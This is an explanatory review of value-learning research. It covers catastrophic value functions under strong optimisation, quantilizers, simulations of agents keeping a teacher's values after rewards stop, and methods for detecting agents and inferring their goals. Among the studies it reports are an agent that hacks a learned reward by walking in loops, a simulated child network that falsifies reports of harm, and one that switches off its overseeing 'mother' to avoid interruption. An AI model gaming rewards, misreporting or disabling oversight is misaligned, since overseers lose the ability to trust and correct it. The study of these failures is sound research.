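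In the simplest version, there are finitely many states with values between 0 and 1, and training limits the fraction of states on which the machine's values differ from people's. If people consider no state perfect, a wrong value for a single state can be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning only one, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The machine's values match theirs except for the crash, which it values at 1.

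Suppose the four outcomes start out equally likely. The machine multiplies the probability of each by e<sup>kg</sup>, where g is the value it assigns to that outcome and k is its power, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With k = 0, the average human value is 0.5. With k = 1, it is 0.49, so the error barely affects the average. With k = 10, the crash has a 70 per cent probability and the average falls to 0.26. As k grows further, the average approaches 0.

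The more states people consider perfect, the more states the machine has to be wrong about for its values to be catastrophic. It must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. If 99 out of 1,000 states are perfect, this requires an error rate of at least 10 per cent. The theorem assumes that people use at least three different values. A lower error rate can still lead to bad outcomes, because the definition of a catastrophe covers only the most extreme case.

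When the states form a continuum, no such threshold exists. However small the permitted error, some catastrophic value function will pass the test. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a spike to the human value function at the worst possible state. The spike is so narrow that testing will almost certainly miss it, but a powerful optimiser will eventually find it.

A machine can care about everything that people care about and still choose badly, because it may make different trade-offs. Suppose a restaurant's owners train a machine to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It could still spend the whole budget on as many cheap meals as possible and leave every customer unhappy. The machine would always choose an outcome where improving one of the two means giving up some of the other, but some of those outcomes may be very bad by the owners' standards.

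All three results show that catastrophic value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues concede that the thin spike isn't a natural function for a machine to learn. They suggest estimating the risk by assuming that training favours simple functions, but the answer would depend on which programming language is used, as it does for Armstrong and Mindermann.

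The results also depend on extreme optimisation, which designers could try to avoid. Cross and colleagues mention *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the best fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. Suppose a machine has 1,000 plans and wrongly rates one disastrous plan above all others. A maximiser will choose it every time, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent will have a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it. This is a large improvement for a machine that plans meals, but a 1 per cent risk is still far too high for one whose mistakes could be irreversible.

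## Simulations in which a teacher's rewards stop

Once a teacher stops giving rewards, an ordinary reinforcement learner goes back to whatever behavior still brings reward. Two simulations, published eleven years apart, tested ways to make a learner adopt the teacher's values.

### A penalty that ends

Potapov and Rodionov tested their stored values in an artificial world with a starting state and ten levels of five states each. From the start, the agent can go to any state on level 1. Each later action takes it up one level, and from level 10 it returns to the start, so a lap takes 11 actions. Every action brings a random bodily reward between 0 and 1. One state on level 10 is dangerous, but only the teacher's social reward indicates the danger. It is −100 for the single action available in that state and 0 for every other action.

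The agent learns by Sarsa, a standard method named after the five things it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. After each action, it corrects its value function:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent found and what it expected. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the agent values some action at 5. The action earns 0.5 and leads to the dangerous state, which the agent already values at −90. The new estimate is 0.5 + 0.9 × (−90) = −80.5. This is 85.5 lower than expected, so Q falls by a tenth of that, from 5 to −3.55. Updates like this spread the penalty backwards through the levels, and the agent learns to turn aside early.

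Once the teacher has gone, the same rule gradually erases the penalty's effect. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but it occasionally picks one at random, and some of these choices lead to the dangerous state. With α at 0.1, each visit without a penalty removes a tenth of the penalty's remaining effect, so about nine tenths is gone after 22 visits.

To prevent this, Potapov and Rodionov have the agent save a copy of Q, written Q′, at the end of the teaching period. They then change all the bodily rewards at random, so the agent has to go on learning and can't simply repeat its old routes. From then on, it uses this rule:

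$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+(1-\gamma)\,\gamma_m\,Q'(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

The reward r is now only bodily, and the stored value serves as an extra, internal reward. Q′ is already a total over many future steps, so adding all of it at every step would count the same future repeatedly. The factor 1 − γ corrects for this. With γ at 0.9, a stored value of −50 adds −5. The last factor, γ<sub>m</sub>, lets the designer exaggerate social rewards during teaching and scale them back afterwards.

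Potapov and Rodionov generated many worlds of three kinds and measured how often each agent ended up in the dangerous state:

| World | Social reward kept | Social reward removed | Removed, with stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action has a fixed result | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Each action has two possible results, with random probabilities | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Each action leads to one of two neighbouring states, with equal probability | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

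The agent with stored values did as well as the agent whose teacher never left. Potapov and Rodionov call this result expected, and the rule nearly guarantees it because the agent keeps a copy of the penalty.

The average rewards in the same table are harder to interpret. If an agent met the penalty on 30.2 per cent of its laps, this would lower its average reward by 0.302 × 100 / 11, or about 2.7 per action. Bodily rewards never exceed 1, so its average reward should be below −1.7, but the reported figure is 0.0. The percentages can't simply be shares of laps either. Where destinations are random, the five states on level 10 are interchangeable apart from the penalty, so an agent that ignored it should reach the dangerous one on about a fifth of its laps, not 78 per cent. The contrast between the agents still holds if Potapov and Rodionov scored them all the same way, but the exact rates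 deserve little weight.

The test was also easy. The agent had a complete list of states, and the routes between them stayed the same after the teacher left. Its stored values included outdated bodily rewards, which hardly matter next to a penalty of 100 but might have obscured a milder social reward. The agent also had no way to reach the teacher's reward channel, so the test did not cover the danger that stored values were supposed to avert.

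### A network that predicts the caregiver's rewards

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) start from the question of why children keep to what their parents taught them when no parent is there to praise them. Their simulated agent moves around a five-by-five grid with a green square and three blocks in random places. It can turn or step forward, and each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, and it then gets a new grid. Each episode lasts 20 steps.

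While the caregiver is present, even a route with six steps forward is worth taking, because its total penalty is only 0.27. Once the caregiver leaves, walking brings the same penalty and no reward. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and an ordinary deep reinforcement learner soon stopped reaching the green square, which was the right choice given the rewards it still received.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's remedy is a second neural network, which they call the internal social reward model. While the caregiver is present, it learns to predict the social reward for each action in each state. Most actions earn none, so they balanced the training examples to include enough rewarded actions. After the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions replace the missing rewards, and the agent keeps learning from them. On average over ten seeds (runs that differ only in the program's random choices),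 this agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver stayed.

They also tested whether what the agent learned carried over to harder grids. The agent first learned on grids with one block and then faced grids with five. With its policy frozen, it could handle some of the new grids. With the network, it could practise on them without a caregiver, and it did significantly better than with a frozen policy. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of an agent that practised with the caregiver's true rewards, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in ten runs.

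Their explanation is that predicting a reward is easier than earning it. To get round five blocks, the agent has to make a series of correct choices. The network only has to recognise whether the next action leads onto the green square, and that task is the same with one block or five.

### When the internal reward is wrong

In another test, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell. It had learned to walk in loops that the network scored highly but that never reached the green square. The drop was limited, from about one goal per episode towards 0.75 on the published graph. But the agent was still hacking a reward, one it had learned from its caregiver, who was no longer there to correct it.

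Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the network's squared error about tenfold. But that error was measured on grids like those used in training, and an agent that maximises the network's output will look for cases where the output is too high. Cross and colleagues exploited the same weakness by adding a narrow spike to a value function.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest a rule for when a learner is ready to do without its caregiver. Let B(n) be the benefit of a network trained on n social rewards, and C(n) the cost to the caregiver and to the learner, whose independence comes later. The learner is ready when

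$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial n}<\frac{\partial C}{\partial n}$$

or, in words, when one more reward would cost more than it improves the network. They admit that the learner can estimate B only weakly, and suggest that cultural evolution has done this for humans. Designers of a new kind of machine have no such history to draw on. The benefit of extra accuracy would also grow with the machine's abilities, because a more capable optimiser finds more of the network's mistakes.

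### A caregiver who rewards helping

The same method can teach an agent to help someone else. In this version, a second player wants to reach the green square, but a boulder blocks the only path. The learner can pick up the boulder and put it elsewhere. The caregiver rewards the learner only when the other player reaches the square.

The learner acquired the habit of helping, but after the caregiver left, it kept the habit only if it had the network. This is the most encouraging result for value learning, because the agent goes on serving another agent's goal even though this slightly disadvantages it. However, the evidence is weaker than for the other results. It comes from three runs, and judging by the graph's scale, even the agents with a caregiver present probably succeeded in well under half of the episodes.

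The learner didn't have to work out what the other player wanted. If the caregiver had rewarded it for walling the player in, the network would have learned to predict that reward instead. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that a human caregiver might naturally praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder, since the learner's part is then done. This learner would conclude that moving boulders was the goal. To avoid that mistake, it would need to infer the caregiver's values, treating the praise as a hint about what the caregiver wants.

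### Storing values or predicting rewards

The two methods behave differently when the world changes. For example, an owner might praise a robot for going to the kitchen, which is to the left of the hallway. A robot that stores values remembers that turning left in the hallway is good. If the owner later moves the kitchen to the right, the stored value sends the robot the wrong way. A network that predicts praise for being in the kitchen is still correct, and the robot can use it to learn the new route. The network also learns only from social rewards, so it doesn't preserve old bodily rewards along with the teaching.

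However, a robot that learns from predicted rewards is again maximising a fixed reward, with the dangers this brings. Potapov and Rodionov's agent isn't free of these dangers either, because it also treats its stored values as a reward. Their simulation couldn't show the agent lingering in a state it overvalued, because every action moved it to another level.

In both experiments, the agent's values all originally came from a teacher's numerical rewards, so neither shows an agent adopting the values of someone who never rewards it. Potapov and Rodionov tested that separately, with a learner that tried actions and counted how often it returned to the same state.

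The teachers were also programs that never made a mistake or lost interest. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, had already argued that a human trainer will often leave before an agent has finished learning, and found that earlier methods did worse when the feedback ended. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), fifty adults with no training in the method watched an agent play simple games and moved a mouse to show how well they thought it was doing. After ten minutes, a network trained to imitate each person's feedback took over for another ten. In the harder games, the success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than for the same learner without human feedback.

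That makes it plausible that people can train such a network, but the result is about skill more than values. The games had their own rewards, such as 10 points for finding a treasure, and these continued after people stopped giving feedback, so the agent never depended on its trainers for its goal. Zhang and colleagues also judged the imitating network mainly by inspecting its predictions and did not compare it with an agent whose feedback simply ended.

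### When other rewards grow

A taught value may last after the teacher leaves and still give way to a larger reward. The 2013 simulation couldn't test this because its bodily rewards were tiny compared with the penalty. Balogh (2026) tested it in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving machines something like maternal instincts, and Balogh asks how a machine could be raised to care.

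In Balogh's simulated world, people ask for water, and a "child" network has two steps to bring it. If the child serves clean water, it receives a thank-you, which counts as a reward of 3. It can also work on its own task for a reward that Balogh can raise. A "mother" network judges the child's actions during training but is absent afterwards.

If the child subtracts a penalty c whenever it lets somebody go thirsty, it will still let them go thirsty once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + c. Potapov and Rodionov's agent has the same weakness, because it adds its stored values to its bodily rewards, and a large enough bodily reward can outweigh them.

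Balogh therefore uses the mother's lessons as a veto. A part of the child learns to rate each action's acceptability between 0 and 1, and the child may choose only among actions rated at least 0.5. If no action reaches 0.5, it must take one with the highest rating. The child's own reward determines which permitted action it chooses but never trains the ratings. In five runs, the mother left after 16 updates, and Balogh then raised the child's reward for its own task from 2 to 60. Harm stayed at the lowest level any policy could have achieved.

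The ratings have to account for later harm as well as immediate harm. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the child can replace the water in one step and serve it in the other. Working on its own task first harms nobody immediately, but leaves too little time to help safely. When Balogh trained the ratings on immediate harm only, they allowed this delay as soon as the mother had left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's network also evaluates one action at a time. That is enough when an agent uses the predictions to plan, but the network would work poorly as a veto.

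The basis for the ratings also matters. Balogh gave the child a new action that falsified the reports of what happened to people. A child that learned from the reports used this action at almost every step. Harmful events then occurred 0.264 times per step, while the reported rate was zero. A child that learned from people's actual condition kept harmful events at the unavoidable rate of about 0.012 per step.

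After the mother leaves, bad advice can wear the lesson away. Letting a request lapse has a rating of 0.2. If a voice that approves of everything supplies a fraction f of the later training signal, the rating moves towards

$$0.2\,(1-f)+f$$

which reaches the threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. With f at 0.40, the veto began to permit lapses after 27 updates.

A learner may also end the teaching. In another version, the child could switch the mother off to stop her interrupting its task. Switching her off became worthwhile once the thank-you was worth less than about 0.82 times the reward for the child's own task. With a thank-you of 3, the reward for the child's own task would have to be above roughly 3.7.

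It is unclear whether the child has adopted anything. In an earlier test, Balogh removed the veto but kept the ratings, and the child still poisoned people in three of five runs, although the ratings were correct. The child could tell which actions were harmful, but it did not act on this knowledge unless the designer forced it to. Balogh has no general result on whether a child would choose to keep the veto. The guarantees also require the designer to supply a definition of harm, a correct model of what each action leads to, and a list of 27 kinds of situation and action.

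### When later training teaches the opposite

A company might train a model to behave well and then train it further on tasks that reward only results. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent in this position that has nothing to protect what it learned earlier. For each kind of situation, the agent tracks how often its environment has rewarded finishing the task and how often it has rewarded following a rule of conduct. It then chooses between the two with probabilities that match those frequencies.

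For example, suppose both counts start at 1 and people reward the agent for following the rule 100 times in a row. The agent then breaks the rule with probability 1/102, or about 1 per cent. Ten rounds of training that reward only the task raise this to 11/112, or about 10 per cent, and 100 rounds raise it to one half. If people had rewarded the agent for following the rule 1,000 times, reaching one half would take 1,000 rounds. Brennan and colleagues also find that, in general, more teaching takes proportionally longer to reverse, but violations can become common well before the agent stops following the rule most of the time.

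Limiting the agent's memory removes much of this protection. If the agent remembers only its last 50 experiences, 25 task-only rounds bring the probability to one half, however long people spent teaching it. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, in which the outcome depended on both the training target and how much earlier experience the network retained. They do not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

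A built-in prohibition would survive any amount of later training, but like frozen values, it can't adapt if it turns out to be wrong. This kind of agent learns whatever its environment rewards, so it learns bad conduct just as effectively in a badly designed environment.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what seven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could learn from social penalties. Each model joins a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, that enforces an arbitrary rule nobody explains. The rule might forbid using a certain door or require people to queue in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks it gets a red cross that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the model's written guess about the rule becomes part of its instructions, and it must act on that guess in new situations without revising it.

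The best model finished its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 per cent of the tests. Because the instructions contained the guess, the experiment shows how well the models inferred and applied a rule, but provides little evidence about whether they adopted it. The models sometimes corrected themselves after receiving a red cross, but learned little from watching other people get one.

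## Simulations in which the learner only watches another agent

A learner without a teacher has little to learn from except what it sees others do. It must recognise that some part of its world is an agent, infer what that agent wants, and then act accordingly. Most simulations stop at inferring values, but in one of Potapov and Rodionov's 2013 experiments, the learner also acts on what it has inferred.

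### Detecting an agent by the length of the description

In Potapov and Rodionov's theory, an infant detects other agents because a world model that includes them is shorter. This isn't obvious, since such a model has more parts, so they tested it by simulating a learner and a partner that act at the same time and jointly determine the next state. Both use Sarsa, the method from the experiment with the dangerous state, and both sometimes act at random. The learner sees each state and its own actions and rewards, but not the partner's actions.

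The simplest description of the learner's history leaves out the partner. It is a table with the probability of each next state, given the current state and the learner's action, plus a record of which state came next. A next state with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to record, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits.

A description that includes the partner needs a bigger table of probabilities, with an entry for every combination of the two agents' actions. It also needs the Sarsa program (a few dozen bytes), the partner's starting values, a list of the partner's random actions, and an equally large table of the partner's rewards. If the partner has four actions, the two tables together are eight times the size of the single table in the simpler description. But the model can usually predict what the partner will do, so each step takes fewer bits to record.

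Suppose the one-agent description takes 400 bits plus 1 bit per step, and the two-agent description takes 2,000 bits plus 0.2 bits per step. After 1,000 steps the totals are 1,400 and 2,200 bits, so the learner should assume it is alone. Both totals reach 2,400 bits at step 2,000. By step 3,000 they are 3,400 and 2,600 bits, and the two-agent description is 2<sup>800</sup> times as probable.

In Potapov and Rodionov's graphs, the two-agent description starts out longer and ends up much shorter, both when actions have fixed results and when the results are partly random. In a world without a partner, the two-agent description would never make up for its extra initial length, so the learner would have no reason to invent a partner.

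One of the paper's formulas looks like a mistake. It assigns −log<sub>2</sub> ε bits per step to marking the partner's random actions, where ε is the fraction of actions that are random. With ε at 0.1 that is 3.3 bits, although naming any one of four actions takes only 2. The correct figure should be about 0.47 bits. If the simulation used the printed formula, it overestimated the length of the two-agent description, so the conclusion would still stand.

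A more serious difficulty is that this method may be unable to detect a partner with settled habits. Suppose the partner has a favourite action in each state and departs from it one time in ten. The two-agent model uses about 0.63 bits per step to record when the partner departs and which of the other three actions it takes. If actions have fixed results, these departures are also the only thing the one-agent table fails to predict, so it needs no more than 0.63 bits either. Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that a Sarsa agent eventually settles down and becomes indistinguishable from a feature of the environment. The two-agent model can therefore save bits only while the partner's habits are changing. The partner in their simulation was still learning, but the mature agents that an infant is meant to learn from may have settled long ago.

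The learner in this experiment also didn't have to find the two-agent model. Potapov and Rodionov wrote it themselves, with the partner's real learning method in it, and measured its length. They didn't consider how a learner would search for such a model. They found that the true model is shorter than one without a partner, but didn't compare it with models that attribute the wrong values to the partner. Armstrong and Mindermann's later theorems suggest that many of those would be nearly as short.

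### Agents and devices

A learner could also compare explanations of something's behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain a falling stone by physics and an animal's movements by what it believes and wants. They describe something as a *device* by listing its response to each input, and as an *agent* by naming a goal it pursues. The same thing can be described both ways. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

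If the two kinds of explanation start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where M<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the observed path if the thing is an agent, averaged over all the goals it might have, and M<sub>d</sub> is the probability of the path if it is a device, averaged over all the ways it might respond.

In the experiments, a triangle moves through a small maze with a red, green, blue and magenta balloon. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons and takes a best move towards it, except in an unknown fraction of moves, which are mistakes. A device reacts to its last move and to whether a wall, an empty cell or a particular balloon is directly in front of it. This gives 24 situations, with four possible moves in each.

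For example, suppose the triangle is already heading right and crosses ten empty cells to the blue balloon by the only shortest route. As a device, it was in the same situation ten times and made the same move each time. Averaged over all the habits it might have had in that situation, the probability of this is 1/286. As an agent heading for the blue balloon, it made no mistakes in ten moves, which has a probability of 1/11 when averaged over all possible mistake rates. Multiplying by 1/4 for the choice of balloon gives 1/44. The probability that it is an agent is therefore

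$$\frac{1/44}{1/44+1/286}\approx 0.87$$

If the same ten moves were wrong for every balloon, an agent could only have made them all by mistake. Assuming one best move at each step, the odds would then be about 2,300 to 1 in favour of a device.

Orseau and colleagues tried six kinds of path. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the path's probability, so lower is better, and a difference of one unit changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

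| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Along the walls, turning whenever one is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
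| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92 per cent) |

The method still favored a goal-directed explanation of the third path, which was nearly twice as long as necessary, because a device explanation fit even worse. This result is encouraging for value learning, since people also reach their goals by roundabout routes.

The fifth result depends on an extra assumption by Orseau and colleagues that the agent can change its goal along the way, with a probability that falls over time. Without this assumption, the agent explanation scores 92.1 (lower is better), which is clearly worse than the device explanation. A learner that didn't allow for goal changes would have classed the triangle as a device and had no reason to infer its goal.

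Both explanations fit the random moves poorly. Assuming that all four moves are equally likely every time gives a score of 138.6, which is lower, and therefore better, than either of theirs. The 92 per cent means only that "device" fit less badly than the other explanation.

The experimenters chose the paths, so there was no correct answer about whether an agent had produced them, and readers can judge the verdicts only by intuition. The experimenters also supplied the map, the four possible goals and the assumption that agents plan well apart from random slips. A person in a real house could have any number of goals, and the longer the list of possible goals, the more likely it is that one will fit the person's behavior by accident.

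Orseau and colleagues also consider letting the devices include every possible program, weighted by length as in AIXI. One such program contains a planner and a goal, and does whatever the agent would do. Calling something an agent can then never shorten its description by more than the length of that planner, however long the learner watches. Penalizing programs for their running time removes this limit, but the agent explanation then gets no penalty for the time spent planning, and nearly everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of the goal twice. Someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize the goal's length, which affects how many things the learner treats as having values.

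### Would it behave differently in a different world?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that watching what a thing does is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water as well as any agent could, so a method that looks only at behaviour may classify the rock as an agent that wants to stop the flow. They also point out that checking whether a goal gives a shorter description of the behaviour fails when there is very little behaviour to describe. If someone only ever makes one choice, between left and right, no description that includes a goal can be shorter than "left".

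Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock is not an agent under this definition because it would not adapt in this way. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a strip of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with a probability of 0.3. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead and lets the mouse learn this, the mouse should start going left. The researchers' algorithms use the results of such experiments to identify which parts of a system make decisions and which outcomes those decisions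 serve. Kenton and colleagues prove that this works under certain assumptions.

Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The same holds for most trained reinforcement learners once their policies are fixed. An infant that used this test on a finished household robot would attribute the robot's goals to the company that trained it, which may be correct but would lead the infant to serve the company.

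The test requires changing people's circumstances to see how they respond, which takes more resources than watching and may do harm. But a learner that lives among people already changes their circumstances somewhat with everything it does.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) looks for a general sign of goal-directed behaviour. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random decision problems with ten states and four actions. They solved half of them for random rewards, assigned random policies to the rest, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. The best clue was whether the policy ever chose to stay in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed did this less and kept more other states within reach. The method requires no list of possible goals, but it doesn't identify the goal. Xu and Rivera also found that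 a classifier could tell from a language model's internal activity whether its training had scored one random word fragment per text or all of them. They treat this as an analogue of sparse and plentiful rewards, but it is unclear how much this difference relates to having a goal.

Whether a system is an agent may depend on the observer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that before judging whether a system is an agent, an observer must choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables can count as causes, and what qualifies as a goal or as adapting. For example, one can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees wants the room to be at 20 degrees. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise assumes that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

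For a scientist, deciding what counts as an agent is mainly a matter of choosing a useful description. The decision matters more for a universally empathic learner, because it is supposed to help whatever it counts as an agent. Someone has to make these choices before the learner starts watching, and the choices partly determine whose values it can discover.

### Finding agents in unlabelled data

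In the simulations above, the experimenters told the learner which object to watch or how many agents there might be. Gunnar Zarncke, who founded an alignment nonprofit, has tried to do without such information. The post *unsupervised agent discovery* describes a program that receives only columns of numbers that change over time and is not told what they measure.

Zarncke's program looks for a kind of boundary that statisticians call a *Markov blanket*. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the boundary includes the bump sensor, which carries information in, and the wheels, which carry effects out. Once one knows what the sensor and wheels are doing, the room and the state of the robot's battery and memory should reveal nothing more about each other. The program groups variables that carry information about each other, then tests whether each group has such a boundary, allowing for a small leak of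 information. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

In simulations with a few simple machines, agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted quickly merged into a single agent. This is a severe problem for value learning because a parent and child, or a nurse and patient, interact all the time. Agents that did exactly the same thing also counted as one. Zarncke gives the example of several solar panels that respond identically to the sun. This could be useful, because a million copies of a sales program would count only once. But a company could easily get around this by making each copy behave slightly differently.

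The program needs a lot of data and has to observe the agents' internal states, so it can't be used on people. Zarncke proposes applying inverse reinforcement learning to the agents it finds, but hasn't built this part, and says the method can't yet discover agents in real-world data. The work continues, and the 2026 project's aims include giving regulators a way to detect agents without relying on what their designers say, according to the Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke*.

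Aneesh Muppidi's Harvard thesis, *Learning to See Agents*, describes a neural network that learns from video without access to the true actions or rewards. The network divides each frame into objects. For each object, it infers a hidden action that would explain how the object moved from one frame to the next, and learns a policy that predicts those actions. In three video-game settings, it predicted agents' actions and goals better than networks that treat all objects alike, with an advantage of up to 33 per cent when the agents or layouts were new.

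One of Muppidi's tests comes from research on infants. The network was trained only on examples of an agent jumping over an obstacle to reach a goal. When Muppidi removed the obstacle, the network predicted that the agent would go straight to the goal. Twelve-month-old infants seem to expect the same, since they look longer if the agent keeps jumping. A network that had only memorised the movement would have predicted another jump, so the result is some evidence that this network represented where the agent was going.

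Muppidi also added the method to the training of reinforcement learners that share an environment with other agents, and their final performance improved by 7.6 per cent. These learners used what they inferred about other agents to do better at their own tasks, and the method did not make them adopt another agent's goal.

### Using one agent as a model for another

People may understand each other partly by imagining what they would do in the other person's place. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) applies this idea to machines. An AI that is an agent can use itself as an example of how agents work and look for parts of the world that behave like a modified version of itself.

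An ordinary reinforcement learner first learns to collect three pieces of food on a 15 × 15 grid. It gets a reward of 1 for each piece and loses 0.01 per step. It has three networks. One turns its observations into a compressed state, another predicts how each action would change that state, and the third estimates the value of the resulting states. A second learner with the same structure, the expert, plays a different game. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the lower-left edge and also loses 0.01 per step.

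The observer starts with a copy of the food collector's networks and watches the expert play, but it isn't given the expert's actions or rewards. Kuhn and colleagues make the task harder by adding a decoy that wanders at random, so the observer has to notice that only one of the two moving objects is worth modelling as an agent.

At each step, the observer supposes that an agent is looking at the grid. It predicts the result of every action open to this agent and estimates how much the agent would value each result. Actions with better results get a higher probability, as in Boltzmann rationality. Averaging over the actions gives a forecast of the next state. Training then adjusts the networks to reduce the sum of three kinds of error:

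- the difference between the forecast and what really happened;
- a penalty for spreading the probability evenly over the actions, so that the observer has to commit itself to a guess;
- a penalty for moving each network away from the food collector's version.

The last penalty encodes the assumption about what agents are like. A random walk is hard to reproduce by making a small change to a food collector, but reproducing the expert's behaviour mainly requires changing what the agent values from food to the lower-left edge.

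Kuhn and colleagues tested the inferred values by having the observer use them to play the edge game itself. They ran the test five times. After 35 episodes, the observer scored far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the expert.

The experiment is important because it combines detecting an agent with learning how it behaves, but it leaves doubt about why the method worked. Kuhn and colleagues did not compare the observer with one that started from random networks, so it is unclear how much the food collector's example contributed. A random walk is also an easy decoy, because nothing can predict it well. An object that follows the walls, a device in Orseau and colleagues' sense, would be a harder decoy because it is easy to predict but has no goal.

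A high score in the edge game doesn't prove that the observer found the expert's goal either. An observer that had learned only "things here move towards the lower left" would also do well. Adding an obstacle, or removing one as Muppidi did, could distinguish these two kinds of observer.

Kuhn and colleagues list further limits. They picked the food collector by hand, and it was built like the expert. They haven't tested what happens when the two are less alike, when several real agents are present, when part of the grid is hidden, or when the expert's policy changes. They also chose the penalty weights without examining how much the result depends on them. Humans differ from neural networks far more than neural networks differ from each other, and an observer that starts from itself may project its own values onto humans.

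Kuhn and colleagues call the task "purely epistemic" and leave for later work a joint policy that would combine the observer's values with those of the agent it watches. In the test, the observer acts on the expert's values only by taking the expert's place, as a robot would if it learned that a person likes coffee and then drank the coffee itself.

### Acting on another agent's values

In Potapov and Rodionov's last experiment, the learner is supposed to help its partner without knowing what the partner wants. The learner's target is the sum of both agents' rewards, but it receives only its own reward and can't see what the partner does.

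The learner estimates the partner's values by experimenting. Whenever it reaches a certain state, it takes the same action for some time and counts how often that state recurs. Then it switches to another action and counts again. The relative frequency serves as an estimate, Q′, of how much the partner values each action in that state. The reasoning is that the partner also influences which states the two reach, so a partner that benefits from what the learner does in some state will learn to bring that state about more often.

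Suppose a robot turns on the radio whenever it and its owner are in the kitchen, and this happens 300 times in 1,000 rounds. It then leaves the radio off for another 1,000 rounds, and they are in the kitchen 100 times. The relative frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25, so the robot concludes that its owner prefers the radio on.

After this exploration, the learner acts to maximise its bodily reward plus Q′. Potapov and Rodionov compared this learner with one that pursues only its own reward and one that receives the partner's true rewards. Their bar chart shows that the partner did worst with the selfish learner. The partner did almost as well with the learner that used the estimates as with the one that received the true rewards. The learner's own reward fell, which they consider acceptable because helping the partner matters more. The results were similar whether actions had fixed or partly random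 outcomes. The chart shows typical cases, but not how much the results varied.

This is the most direct test of the proposal in this group of simulations, because the learner gives up some of its own reward to serve values it was never told about. Counting how often states recur also has an advantage over passive watching, because the learner changes what happens in a state and checks whether the partner adapts, much as Kenton and colleagues later recommended.

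But a state can recur for reasons unrelated to what the partner wants. If the robot locks the kitchen door while its owner is inside, both will be in the kitchen for all 1,000 rounds, and by this measure she would appear to value being locked in far more than the radio.

Whether this can happen depends on the layout of the world. In the experiment with the dangerous state, every lap passes through the same starting state, so the learner's actions on one lap don't directly affect where it goes on the next. The measure would work well there, because as long as the learner behaves the same way everywhere else, its action in a state can change how often that state recurs only by changing the partner's behaviour. A house doesn't return to a starting state in this way. A more careful learner could check how often the state recurs before the partner could have discovered what the learner does there.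 For example, the owner can't come to the kitchen for the radio until she has heard it once, but a locked door keeps her there the first time.

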